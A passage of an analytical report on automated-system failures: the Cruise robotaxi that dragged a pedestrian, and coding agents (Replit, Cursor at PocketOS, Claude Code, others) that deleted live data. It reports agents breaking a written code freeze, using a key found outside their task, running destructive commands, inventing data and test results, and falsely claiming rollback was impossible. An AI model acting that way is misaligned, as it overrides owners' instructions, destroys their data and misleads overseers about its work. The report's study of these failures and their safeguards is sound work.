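| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a problem with the wheels and orders a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled, and firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free the woman, who had serious injuries. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said the robotaxi's second movement had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused some. Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse.

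### Why the car moved again

When the car's software detected a collision, it estimated its severity and chose a response. According to Exponent, it used the type of object hit and whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The software instead recorded a side impact, which it ranked as less severe, so it chose an "outermost lane stop", in which the car drives to the edge of the road before parking.

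Such a rule makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Other drivers may run into it, and fire engines may not be able to pass. After a light side impact, pulling over lowers the risk.

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the safe state that the car is designed to reach. California's regulations define it as a low-risk state that a driverless vehicle enters automatically when its driving system fails, or when a human driver does not take over on request. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the industry's standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. A car parked at the kerb can meet that definition even if it injured somebody on the way there.

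The false belief was that the car had hit something at its side. If that had been true, and the woman had been lying clear of the wheels, the car could have pulled over without touching her again, and its operator would have wanted it to. The case therefore passes the working test only on the condition that she was clear of the wheels, and a person knocked down by the side of a car may fall close to it. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed "an impact of some sort" and would not have driven on without investigating. That applies to side impacts too, so the rule allowed the car to move based on rather weak evidence even when the software had located the impact correctly.

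The car drove on because it misjudged where the woman was. Exponent found that the car's trouble in classifying her did not affect what it did after the impact, because the collision software sorted objects into only two groups and treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or another large object as a possible person. Cruise's chief legal officer, however, described the DMV's main concern as roughly that the car drove on because it did not recognise a human being.

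A second false belief contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, beside a cycle lane, so it had no need to pull over. Its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software concluded that it still had to find an acceptable place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite the mistake about the impact.

### How a frontal impact became a side impact

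The collision software worked out where an impact had occurred from the positions of objects the car had been tracking just beforehand. It got these positions from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Exponent found that the lidar's view of the woman was largely blocked in the last moments, which Koopman attributes to the car's own body. Only her raised leg was still in view, bent up and out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

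The robotaxi first detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before hitting her, labelled her correctly, and tracked her well until the Nissan struck her. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the tracking became intermittent. The software last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. By the time of impact, it was registering only "occupied space" in front of the car. It braked for that space and moments later classified the collision as a side impact.

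| Source of error | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | It could see only the woman's leg just before the impact | Input failure |
| Tracking | The position the software used for her was not where she was | Inference failure |
| Map | The edge of the outermost lane had the wrong label | Knowledge failure |
| Left-side camera | Her feet and lower legs were in view throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them | Inference failure and checking failure |

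Most troublingly, the software briefly detected the pedestrian's legs on camera while she was under the car but did not act on this. There were other signs too, since the anti-lock brakes came on as the front wheel ran over her and the car rose and fell. At 3.45 the next morning, a Cruise director used data from the company's remote assistance centre to work out that the car had moved with her underneath. When a colleague asked him about it, he mentioned the vertical movement in the video.

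Koopman writes that the car acted as though it had forgotten her. A driver who sees someone knocked down a few feet away and then loses sight of her will assume she is still nearby. Before moving, the software could have checked for any pedestrian who had disappeared from its tracking in the seconds before the collision. It had the data to do this, but nothing in the timeline suggests that it did.

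### Why the lack of a fault does not settle the matter

Exponent found no evidence that a fault in the vehicle, its sensors, its computers or its software had contributed to the accident. On the morning of the crash, the car had issued a recalibration request for its right front camera, but technicians recalibrated it and tests confirmed that the problem was gone.

This finding means that the car worked as designed. Even a fully working lidar can't detect anything through bodywork, and the software applied the rule for side impacts as written. Another car of the same model with the same software would probably have dragged her too. Koopman uses the term "functional insufficiencies" for weaknesses like these, which make a system unsafe without any part breaking, so an engineer who looks only for broken parts will miss them.

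A month before Exponent finished, Cruise had filed a recall notice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describing a defect in its collision software, which could make a car pull over when it should stay still. The notice doesn't contradict Exponent's finding, since a design can be dangerous even when every component meets its specification. Exponent's finding is also limited in scope, because the consultancy did not review Cruise's overall approach to safety and did not have time to evaluate every relevant aspect of the software's design.

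### Why the car stopped after 20 feet

The robotaxi could have dragged the woman much further. Quinn Emanuel reports that Cruise had programmed its cars to travel as far as 100 feet, or a whole block, to find a safe place to stop. The company's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told a meeting the day after the crash that it was good this car had stopped after 20 feet.

The car stopped because of her body's effect on the wheels. At 3.8 seconds, she was resisting the car's motion enough to trigger traction control, which limits wheelspin. The left rear wheel was also turning at a different speed from the other three. The software added up this difference as the car moved, and at 5.8 seconds the total was large enough for it to diagnose a malfunction. According to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on Quinn Emanuel's timeline, the specific diagnosis was a failed wheel-speed sensor.

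Cruise's cars rated their malfunctions from 1 to 5, and the rating determined what kind of minimal risk condition a car would try to reach.

| Level | What the car would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Finish the current trip, then return for repair |
| 3 | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Slow gradually to a stop, steering clear of high-risk places such as junctions |
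| 5 | Stop quickly in its lane |

Exponent describes the robotaxi's response as an immediate stop. Koopman disagrees and applies the level 4 wording, which fits the three seconds the car took to halt.

A second mistaken diagnosis limited the harm from the first. The pedestrian's body had held back a wheel, and the software misdiagnosed this as a failed wheel-speed sensor. It ended its search for a parking place because it classified the car as unfit to continue, and it never identified that a person was under the car. Nothing else in the record suggests that the car would have stopped early.

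### The value of a three-second wait

Cruise's remote assistants, who worked in Arizona, could see and hear what was happening around a car once it had connected to them. Koopman puts the connection within five seconds of the impact. The car had first stopped at 1.78 seconds, so the wait it needed was

5 − 1.78 = 3.22 seconds

The car waited 0.05 seconds. If it had stood still for a little over three seconds, it would have connected to a remote human assistant before it moved. Even if the assistant had then needed ten seconds to understand the scene, the car would have blocked its lane for only about 13 seconds longer, and it was already in the lane where it was supposed to stop. Pausing makes most sense when, as here, a delay does little harm and a wrong move can't be undone.

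The evidence for the five seconds is not entirely consistent. In notes from an internal Cruise review, one remote assistant recalled seeing the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and hearing bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not verify either account, because one assistant declined an interview and the other did not reply. Two weeks after the crash, Cruise told the DMV that remote assistance (RA) had been connected when the car moved forward. But Luu quotes a message from the morning after the crash in which Cruise's chief operating officer wrote that the car had moved "before RA connection". If he was right, the car would have had to wait longer than three seconds. The argument for waiting hardly changes, since the car gained nothing by moving.

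A stronger reason for doubt is that a person in the loop might have made the same mistake. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise staff prepared to tell NHTSA that remote assistance had characterised the accident as a "minor collision", for which pulling over was the designed response. The company's incident team also first labelled it a minor collision. The first video the car sent was three seconds long and low-resolution. Waiting would have helped only if the remote assistant had looked at the left-side camera or taken the bumps seriously before letting the car go.

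Koopman thinks outside pressure to clear stopped cars quickly may explain why Cruise did not build in a pause. In the months before the crash, stranded robotaxis had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and the city had complained loudly. He argues that a brief wait after a collision is still justified, because nobody can predict what the scene around the car will look like.

### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

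In its public statement accompanying the two investigations, Cruise wrote that a hit-and-run driver had launched the woman into the path of its car, "which unavoidably struck her". The police also considered the Nissan's driver most at fault, though they also cited the woman. Koopman agrees that the driver behaved badly, but argues that the robotaxi missed several chances to reduce the danger.

The robotaxi could have slowed down while the pedestrian was crossing. Instead, it sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, because it correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California law that tells drivers to reduce their speed when they approach a pedestrian on a crossing. A slower car would also have had more room to stop when she came back into the lane.

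The robotaxi could also have predicted the first collision. Nearly five seconds before it hit the woman, it was predicting paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a crash between them. Its planning software checked only whether either would get in its way, but not whether they might hit each other. The robotaxi could have started to brake once they collided if its software had treated that crash as a danger to the robotaxi.

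The dispute over braking turns on a fraction of a second. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided her completely if it had begun to brake at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. At that moment the car was 21.5 feet away and she had only just landed in its lane. Koopman is therefore right that the car could physically have stopped in time, but it would have had to order the brakes at the instant she landed, with no time to recognise what had happened. The chance looks much better if the clock starts when the Nissan hit her:

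2.9 − 0.78 = 2.12 seconds

A computer might reasonably notice a collision in the next lane and start braking within two seconds. Exponent writes that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That claim is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure.

A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds for a person to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking, a total of at least 3.1 seconds, and only 2.9 were available. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, from a machine that can safely accelerate towards a pedestrian to a human who could not have reacted in time. The industry often promotes driverless cars by citing their better sensors and faster reactions, so it can't easily use human reaction times to defend a car that reacts slowly.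 Braking even half a second before the impact would have made it less severe, though Exponent did not calculate by how much.

Cruise's account is strongest on the first collision, in which its car played no part, defensible on the second, and much weaker on the dragging. The Nissan's driver put the woman in the robotaxi's path but had no influence on whether the robotaxi drove off again after stopping. Of the two firms that Cruise hired, Exponent found that a human would have stayed put, and Quinn Emanuel calls the hit-and-run "only part of the story".

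Vogt reportedly called the accident an extremely rare "edge case". It was the first time a Cruise robotaxi had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving, which gives his description some support. But according to the recall notice, the same thing could happen after a collision with any pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of the car, such as someone who had tripped, even if no other car had hit them first.

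### The recall and the new demands on Cruise

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had improved its ability to detect people under or near a car. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify doing so. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because of how the car had behaved and because the company had not told the department about the dragging. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere, and on 2 November it recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems.

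The recall consisted of a software update. Cruise said the new software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, and promised to install it before any car drove without a human again. Such an update could work in two ways. It could locate impacts more accurately, so that the software recognises a frontal collision as frontal, or it could keep the car still whenever the location of the impact is in doubt. The second approach would also protect people in accidents that the improved sensing misreads, but stopped cars would block lanes more often.

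Regulators mostly asked for evidence and reports. Before considering lifting the suspension, the DMV wanted an analysis of the causes, proof that Cruise had tested its changes, and an assessment of whether moving off after a complete stop was an unreasonable risk. Under the federal rules in force in 2023, a company had one day to report a crash that caused injury, and had to update the report after 10 and 30 days. The report had to cover what happened before, during and after the crash. In January 2024 Cruise offered a third regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, $75,000 and more data about collisions and minimal risk conditions. None of these measures required a car to stand still for a minimum time after hitting something.

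Koopman wants a car that has been in a collision to locate every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, before it moves again. He also wants remote assistants to call the emergency services as soon as they suspect an injury. Quinn Emanuel's account gives no sign that anyone at Cruise did so that night. A bystander called 911 two minutes after the crash.

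## A coding agent that deleted a live database during a code freeze

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database despite written instructions to change nothing without permission. The Cruise robotaxi, by contrast, had no instructions to stay where it was after the crash. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. Lemkin, who doesn't write code, was trying to build a commercial app by describing it to the agent.

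Lemkin reported on the experiment in daily posts on X, with screenshots of the agent's replies. Those posts and a statement from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, are most of the public evidence. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It adds that the agent ran on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

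### From the first prompt to the rollback

NDTV calls the project a 12-day experiment. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) goes through Lemkin's posts by date, and *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (The Register, 2025) covers the days after the deletion.

| Date in July 2025 | What Lemkin reported |
|---|---|
| 10 | He starts to build the app |
| 13 | The agent has added invented people to the database and overwritten it without asking |
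| 16 | The agent admits that it made up test results |
| 17 | It produces fake data and fake reports, and misreports a test |
| 18 | The live database is empty, and the agent admits deleting it |
| 19 | The rollback has worked, although the agent had called it impossible, and he resumes work |
| 20 | The agent breaks another freeze |

The deleted records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to a message from the agent quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. In the same message, the agent said it had "destroyed months of work", but the project was only nine days old, though some of the data may have taken longer to collect.

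### The command and the empty queries

LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), citing Lemkin's screenshots, reports that the agent identified the command as `npm run db:push`. The name doesn't show exactly what ran, because `npm run` starts whatever command a project has stored under that name. A "push" normally changes a database to match its schema, the description of its tables and columns in the app's code. *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, by the database tool company Prisma, lists such commands among those that cause most data loss by agents.

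A push can delete data even if the command doesn't contain the word "delete". For example, if somebody has removed a table of executives from the schema but the live database still has it, the tool may remove the table and every record in it to make the database match the schema.

The agent later wrote that it had seen "empty database queries" before it ran the command, meaning that its searches had returned no records. Its most likely false belief, inferred from its later messages, is that the database was empty. If that had been true, the push would have destroyed nothing, so the case passes the first half of the working test. It fails the second half because Lemkin had forbidden changes and did not want the command run even on an empty database.

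It is unclear why the searches would have come back empty while the records were still there.

| Possible explanation | What would follow |
|---|---|
| A search looked in the wrong place or failed without an error message | The agent took a failed search for an empty database, an input or inference failure |
| An earlier command had already removed the records | The agent was right that the database was empty, and the push did not cause the loss |
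| There were no empty searches, and the agent made up the explanation afterwards | The belief behind the command is unknown, and the explanation is a reporting failure |

The second possibility deserves more attention, since Lemkin had complained five days earlier that the agent was overwriting the database. Most reports accept the agent's statement that the push did the damage.

If the first explanation is right, the agent also failed to check its belief. It could have counted the records in each table or opened the app's own list of executives. Either check would have taken seconds and left the data unchanged.

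### A freeze that consisted of instructions

A code freeze is a period when nobody may change a program, often so that people can test it before release. Lemkin's freeze consisted of written instructions to the agent. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes two of them from a project file called replit.md: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and "always show ALL proposed changes before implementing".

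Running the push broke both instructions, whatever the agent believed about the data, and would have done so even if it had repaired the app. Following the second instruction would have given Lemkin a chance to stop the command, but that might not have saved the data, because someone who doesn't write code could easily approve `npm run db:push` without realising that it can delete records.

The instructions were only text in the model's input, so they could make a forbidden command less likely but could not block it. Software that enforced the freeze would have blocked the command. Lemkin concluded on 20 July that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and said the agent broke his new freeze seconds after he posted this.

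Lemkin also said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this", but accounts differ on what "this" was. In The Register's report, the remark follows a description of invented records. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, from Lemkin's organisation, links the eleven warnings to the freeze. The quoted lines in replit.md are better evidence that he had forbidden changes.

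### The false claim that rollback was impossible

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of his database and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, so both statements were wrong. Hackaday nevertheless repeated the agent's claim that everything was lost.

The correct answer was in Replit's quick-start guide. A passage quoted by The Stack says that a rollback reverts the app to an earlier checkpoint, including "any database changes". Masad said the agent lacked access to "the proper internal docs". If so, the error began with a lack of knowledge. The agent also failed to check its belief, though it could have said it didn't know or suggested trying the feature. Instead, it wrongly told Lemkin that the database couldn't be rolled back.

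This error could have made a temporary loss permanent. SaaStr says the false claim "nearly prevented data recovery". If Lemkin had believed it and spent three days rebuilding, he would have had to choose between the old records and three days of new work, because a rollback discards all work done after the checkpoint.

Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known more about AI at the time. The Stack suggests that he should have read the manual. That criticism is partly fair, but Replit was selling the product to people with no programming experience, who are especially likely to ask the agent what the product can do.

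### When the 4,000 invented people appeared

Many reports mention about 4,000 fictional users. The chronology suggests that the agent began inventing user data before the deletion, although SFist presents the data as part of an attempt to cover the deletion up. Rebholz dates the first invented people to 13 July, and Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* also puts them at about day four. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Lemkin complaining about fake data on 17 July, the day before he reported the deletion.

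The Register takes the figure of 4,000 from a LinkedIn video in which Lemkin described a database of that many records, full of fictional people. None of these three accounts includes the figure. Lemkin may have meant the people invented on 13 July, a later batch or the total. The agent was inventing people well before the deletion, but the date of the full set is less certain.

The data invented on 13 July can't have been meant to hide the deletion, which had not happened yet, but it could have hidden something else. Lemkin complained on 17 July that the agent kept "covering up bugs and issues" with fake data. An agent that fills an empty page with made-up people may be trying to make a broken app look finished, or it may be producing sample data, as programmers often do when testing a page, without recognising that this user wanted only real records.

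### Error or concealment?

Lemkin wrote that the agent "hid and lied about" the deletion. According to SFist, Replit blamed "hallucination" for the agent's claim that the loss was irreversible. If the agent erred and then misdescribed its own system, the case is a mistake, as Shah and colleagues use the term. If it knew what it had done and tried to keep Lemkin from finding out, part of the case would count as misalignment, because the agent was pursuing an aim that conflicted with his.

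Two of Lemkin's observations support the view that the agent concealed what it had done. First, when the records were missing, the agent wrote that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data", without mentioning its own command. Second, it claimed that the app's unit tests, which check small parts of a program, had passed. Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, quotes Lemkin as saying that he discovered the problem when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain why.

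Athrappully also reports that the agent wrote an apology letter "full of half truths", which left out the worst facts. But the letter probably concerned the earlier fake data and test results rather than the deletion, because Tom's Hardware places it on day 8, before Lemkin discovered the deletion on day 9.

The false claim about rollback looks more like an error than an attempt at concealment. It made the deletion seem worse than it was, which would not have helped to hide it, and the missing documentation is a simple explanation for it. The agent also plainly admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked about it directly. But it could still have concealed the deletion before he asked, and Replit had a commercial interest in calling the false claim a hallucination.

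The agent's own words can't establish what happened. Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes, repeating the charge almost word for word, and said it had "panicked instead of thinking". When he asked for a score, it rated the disaster 95 out of 100. *I destroyed months of your work in seconds*, a LinkedIn post about the case, suggests that this language comes from the training text, which includes posts by distressed beginners who accidentally deleted their own databases. A model that has learned from such posts can generate "I panicked" whether it made an error, hid one or never saw an empty query.

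A complete log would be much more useful.

| What to look for | Would suggest error | Would suggest concealment |
|---|---|---|
| The model's input when it wrote that "something happened" | The push command was no longer there | The command and its result were there |
| The model's chain of thought, if Replit kept it | It treats the loss as unexplained | It mentions the deletion and plans to leave it out |
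| The unit tests | The agent misread the results or never ran the tests | The agent altered the tests after the deletion so that they would pass |
| What it had read about rollback | Nothing, or an unclear passage | The passage saying that rollback covers databases |

Most of these signs would not prove concealment on their own, since a model can overlook a command that is still in its input. The strongest evidence would be a plan not to mention the deletion.

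Replit's checkpoints save the conversation with the agent as well as the database, so besides reading the log, engineers may have been able to restore a copy of the project and run the agent many times from the same point. If the agent still denied that rollback was possible even when given the right documentation, missing documentation would not be enough to explain the denial. Such tests would have been useful in the postmortem that Masad promised "to determine exactly what happened".

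Based on the public evidence, error is the better explanation for the rollback claim. It is unclear whether error also explains the false test results and the message about the missing data, because nobody outside Replit can tell what the model's input contained at the time.

### One database for development and production

Replit's agent could delete live records while building the app because development and production shared one database. Lemkin knew that software companies normally keep the two separate, but SaaStr admits his team never imagined that Replit didn't. In a SaaStr write-up of a podcast a week later, he explained that such apps share a database "for speed, which is magic when you start". A beginner has only one database to set up, and every change appears in the live app immediately.

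With separate databases, the agent works on a development database that contains sample records or a copy of the real ones, and its password or access key opens only that database. If it runs a destructive push, the development database is lost and customers notice nothing. This protects the live data even if the agent holds a false belief and ignores its instructions, as long as it can't obtain the key to the live database.

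Masad announced this separation on 20 July, together with other changes that address different parts of the accident.

| Change | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | Commands run during development reach live records | A person can still apply a destructive change to production |
| Restoring a whole project with one click | Data is hard to recover after a mistake | The user loses work done since the checkpoint |
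| Compulsory search of Replit's documentation | The agent gives false answers about its own system | The agent can misread what it finds |
| A mode for planning and chat only | The agent changes the app during a discussion | The agent can still break a freeze once the user leaves that mode |

SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Removing the agent's ability to run commands in that mode would help. A user who wanted the agent to repair one page without touching the rest of the app would still depend on written instructions.

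Replit has since separated the development and production databases for all new apps, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. A new app starts with a clean production database, the agent's changes go to the development database, and a developer has to move them into production by hand. Replit had also said it would move existing apps to this setup automatically.

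Replit's current documentation describes "routines", which run recurring work on a schedule. A user may not be watching when they run, so limits on what the agent can reach matter more than the chance to interrupt it. Replit also plans to let the agent help manage data migrations, the step that moves changes into production. Someone would then need to check each migration for deletions before it ran, because it could remove live records even though the development and production databases were separate.

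## Agents that misjudged what a deletion would reach

Replit's remedy was to separate test data from live data, but such a separation can fail. In several cases from 2026, a coding agent deleted something it apparently thought was temporary or used only for testing, and the deletion removed data that people needed.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, the programming tool whose support bot had invented a login policy a year earlier, and it was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes this sequence:

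1. During a routine task in staging, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with a password or key.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage space much like a disk, at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a key to Railway's systems. It found one in a file unrelated to its task.
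4. It sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the token and the volume's identification code.
5. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and the backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

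When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had "guessed" that the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot. But it is plausible that the agent guessed, since deleting production data would not have repaired a credential in staging. The request also identified the volume only by a code, which did not show which environment it belonged to.

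The agent therefore probably believed, wrongly, that the volume served only staging. If that had been true, PocketOS would have lost test data at most. The case still passes only half of the working test, because Crane had not asked the agent to delete anything or to use a key it found elsewhere. The agent also failed to check what was using the volume, which a read-only request for the volume's details should have shown.

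Crane says the agent broke both Cursor's safety rules and his project's own rules. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands, but that rule concerns Git, a program that stores past versions of code, and did not literally cover a storage volume. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, which fits what happened better. The violation is less clear-cut than the Replit agent's, where the user had forbidden all changes.

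Reports differ about the agent's task. Java Companion's *How Claude Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds* describes a database migration that the agent interpreted as clearing the environment. Crane, who was much closer to the events, mentions no migration. Nobody seems to have published the full log.

### What the token could do

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. Crane writes that Railway never warned him that the token could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token had the same unlimited power. Railway disputes the second point. In the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access and says this token had the broadest.

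| Kind of access | What it reaches | Would it have prevented this deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the customer's account | No |
| Workspace token | One workspace, which can hold several projects | Not if the production volume was in that workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | Yes, if limited to staging |
| OAuth, for outside apps | Whatever the user has agreed to | Depends on what the user agreed to |

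Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

Both sides have a point. If Railway's list is accurate for April, Crane could have chosen a narrower token. But the three kinds of token limit where the holder can act, and Railway's description mentions no limit on what the holder can do there. Crane would presumably have needed production access to change the web addresses of live services. Based on Railway's description, even a token for production alone could have been used to delete the production volume.

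### Where the backups were

Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". A short calculation shows why the location of a backup matters so much:

P(losing both) = P(losing the live data) × P(losing the backup, given the loss of the live data)

Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance of losing its live data in a given year. If its backup is stored elsewhere and has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the company has a 0.01 per cent chance of losing both. If the backup is in the same volume, any accident that deletes the volume destroys both copies, so the chance of losing both is 1 per cent.

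PocketOS later recovered its data. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. In a 27 April post reproduced by Tom's Hardware (2026), Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Abdelwahab says PocketOS was running again "with all their data". Crane wrote his longer account before the recovery, so it describes a three-month gap. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how PocketOS combined the recovered database with bookings made in the meantime.

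The incident was possible mainly because Railway had two rules for deleting a volume. A customer who deleted one on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent `volumeDelete` deleted it immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to programs and now delays the deletion of backups too.

### Live databases mistaken for test databases

In the PocketOS case, the agent misjudged a volume. Two reports from July 2026 involve a database address instead.

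AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a developer using Claude Opus 5 to repair the database schema of a personal project. On 28 July the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For some comparisons, the tool uses a disposable "shadow database" that it empties and rebuilds. The agent's command gave the production database's address as the shadow database, and the tool deleted all 22 tables.

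The agent most likely believed that the address led to a disposable database. Comparing it with the database address the live app used would have exposed the error in seconds. But the agent may have known that this was the live database and wrongly believed that a command called "diff" would only read it. In that case, it needed to look up what the tool does to a shadow database. The evidence consists of the developer's Reddit post and two articles about it, which can't establish which belief the agent held. The agent was able to delete the data because the developer had given it access to production. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

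Two weeks earlier, according to another entry in the AI Incident Database (2026), an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran tests for the developer Bruno Lemos. It then cleaned up with the command `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`, which empties the users table and every table that refers to it. The test database address in the project's settings pointed to the live database.

This was an input failure because the false belief came from the project's own files. A human programmer who trusted the same setting and ran the same cleanup would also have emptied the tables. Counting the users first might have exposed the mistake, because a test database seldom contains a company's real customers. The deletion was possible because the address in the test settings gave permission to delete live records.

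### 48,218 files behind 614 junctions

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The developer had asked it to make 11 repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly, and the eleventh was to replace an old test folder, called a mirror, with a new one.

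The mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder with no files of its own that points to another folder on the same computer. Programs can open it like any other folder, so a test copy can use a large collection of data without duplicating it. In this invented example, `mirror\prices` is a junction that points to `live\prices`:

1. A cleanup program starts in `mirror`, where it has permission to delete everything.
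2. It finds `prices`, which looks like an ordinary folder, and opens it.
3. Windows shows it the files in `live\prices`.
4. The program deletes those files one by one, although each appears to have an address inside `mirror`.

The safe method is to delete the junction without opening it, which removes the pointer and leaves the live files untouched.

The agent had anticipated a similar danger. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the agent wrote a Python cleanup program with a safeguard against following symbolic links. Symbolic links and junctions both point to other locations, but Windows treats them as different kinds of object, so the safeguard did not recognise junctions. The agent falsely believed that everything the program could reach through the mirror belonged to the mirror, probably because it did not know enough about junctions.

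Of the 2026 cases, this one most clearly involves a false belief. It meets both parts of the working test, because the developer wanted the old mirror replaced and deleting it would have been harmless if the belief had been true.

The mirror had 7,332 ordinary files of its own, but the program deleted 55,550. If the agent had first run the program in a mode that only listed its targets, either the total or the real location of each file would have revealed the error.

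The loss was possible because there was no copy elsewhere. The developer had a Git repository, but it was on the same computer, and the program deleted most of its contents too. Git could still list 7,221 file names but could no longer restore the files. Commenters on Reddit blamed the developer for not keeping a copy on a remote service such as GitHub. The developer has since deleted the post, so outsiders can't easily check the details, although the published file counts add up.

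### Names that changed their meaning

A command often refers to its target by a variable, a name that stands for something else. In three other cases, the agent apparently misunderstood what the variable stood for.

| Case | Name in the command | What the agent apparently took it to mean | What it meant when the command ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of GPT-5.6 | `$HOME` | A temporary folder | The user's home folder, with all their personal files |
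| Sebastien Guillemot, a developer | A variable used in both a test and its cleanup | Leftovers from the test | His home folder |
| The Mythic Society, a heritage group in Bengaluru | `$1` | A folder of cached files | Nothing, so the command tried to delete everything on the system |

According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), GPT-5.6 sometimes tried to point `$HOME` to a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. He said this happened most often when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps commands away from the rest of the computer. OpenAI knew of "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder.

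Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Claude Opus 4.8 deleted the home folder of a developer, Guillemot, while testing whether a script would refuse to delete it. The script correctly identified the folder as dangerous to delete, but the cleanup after the test used the same variable, which still pointed to the home folder. Guillemot had no daily backup but recovered most of his data from other records.

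The Mythic Society lost about 15 per cent of its archive, including the only photographs of some heritage sites, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* (2026). On 19 July an agent running Claude Fable 5 was clearing cached files in a Linux system on a Windows computer. The wrong kind of quotation marks made `$1` blank too early, and the deletion spread to the Windows drives, which the Linux system could also reach. The agent noticed and twice tried to stop the command, but a safety filter blocked both attempts. The blog's technical account should be treated with some caution because it claims that the delete command gained higher privileges as it ran, when such a command has only the privileges of the account that runs it.

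In all three cases, the agent could have caught the mistake by printing the full list of targets immediately before deleting them, using the same variable in the same place. Checking the variable earlier would not have been enough for `$HOME` or `$1`, because its value depended on where the command ran.

### Amazon's Kiro and the 13-hour interruption

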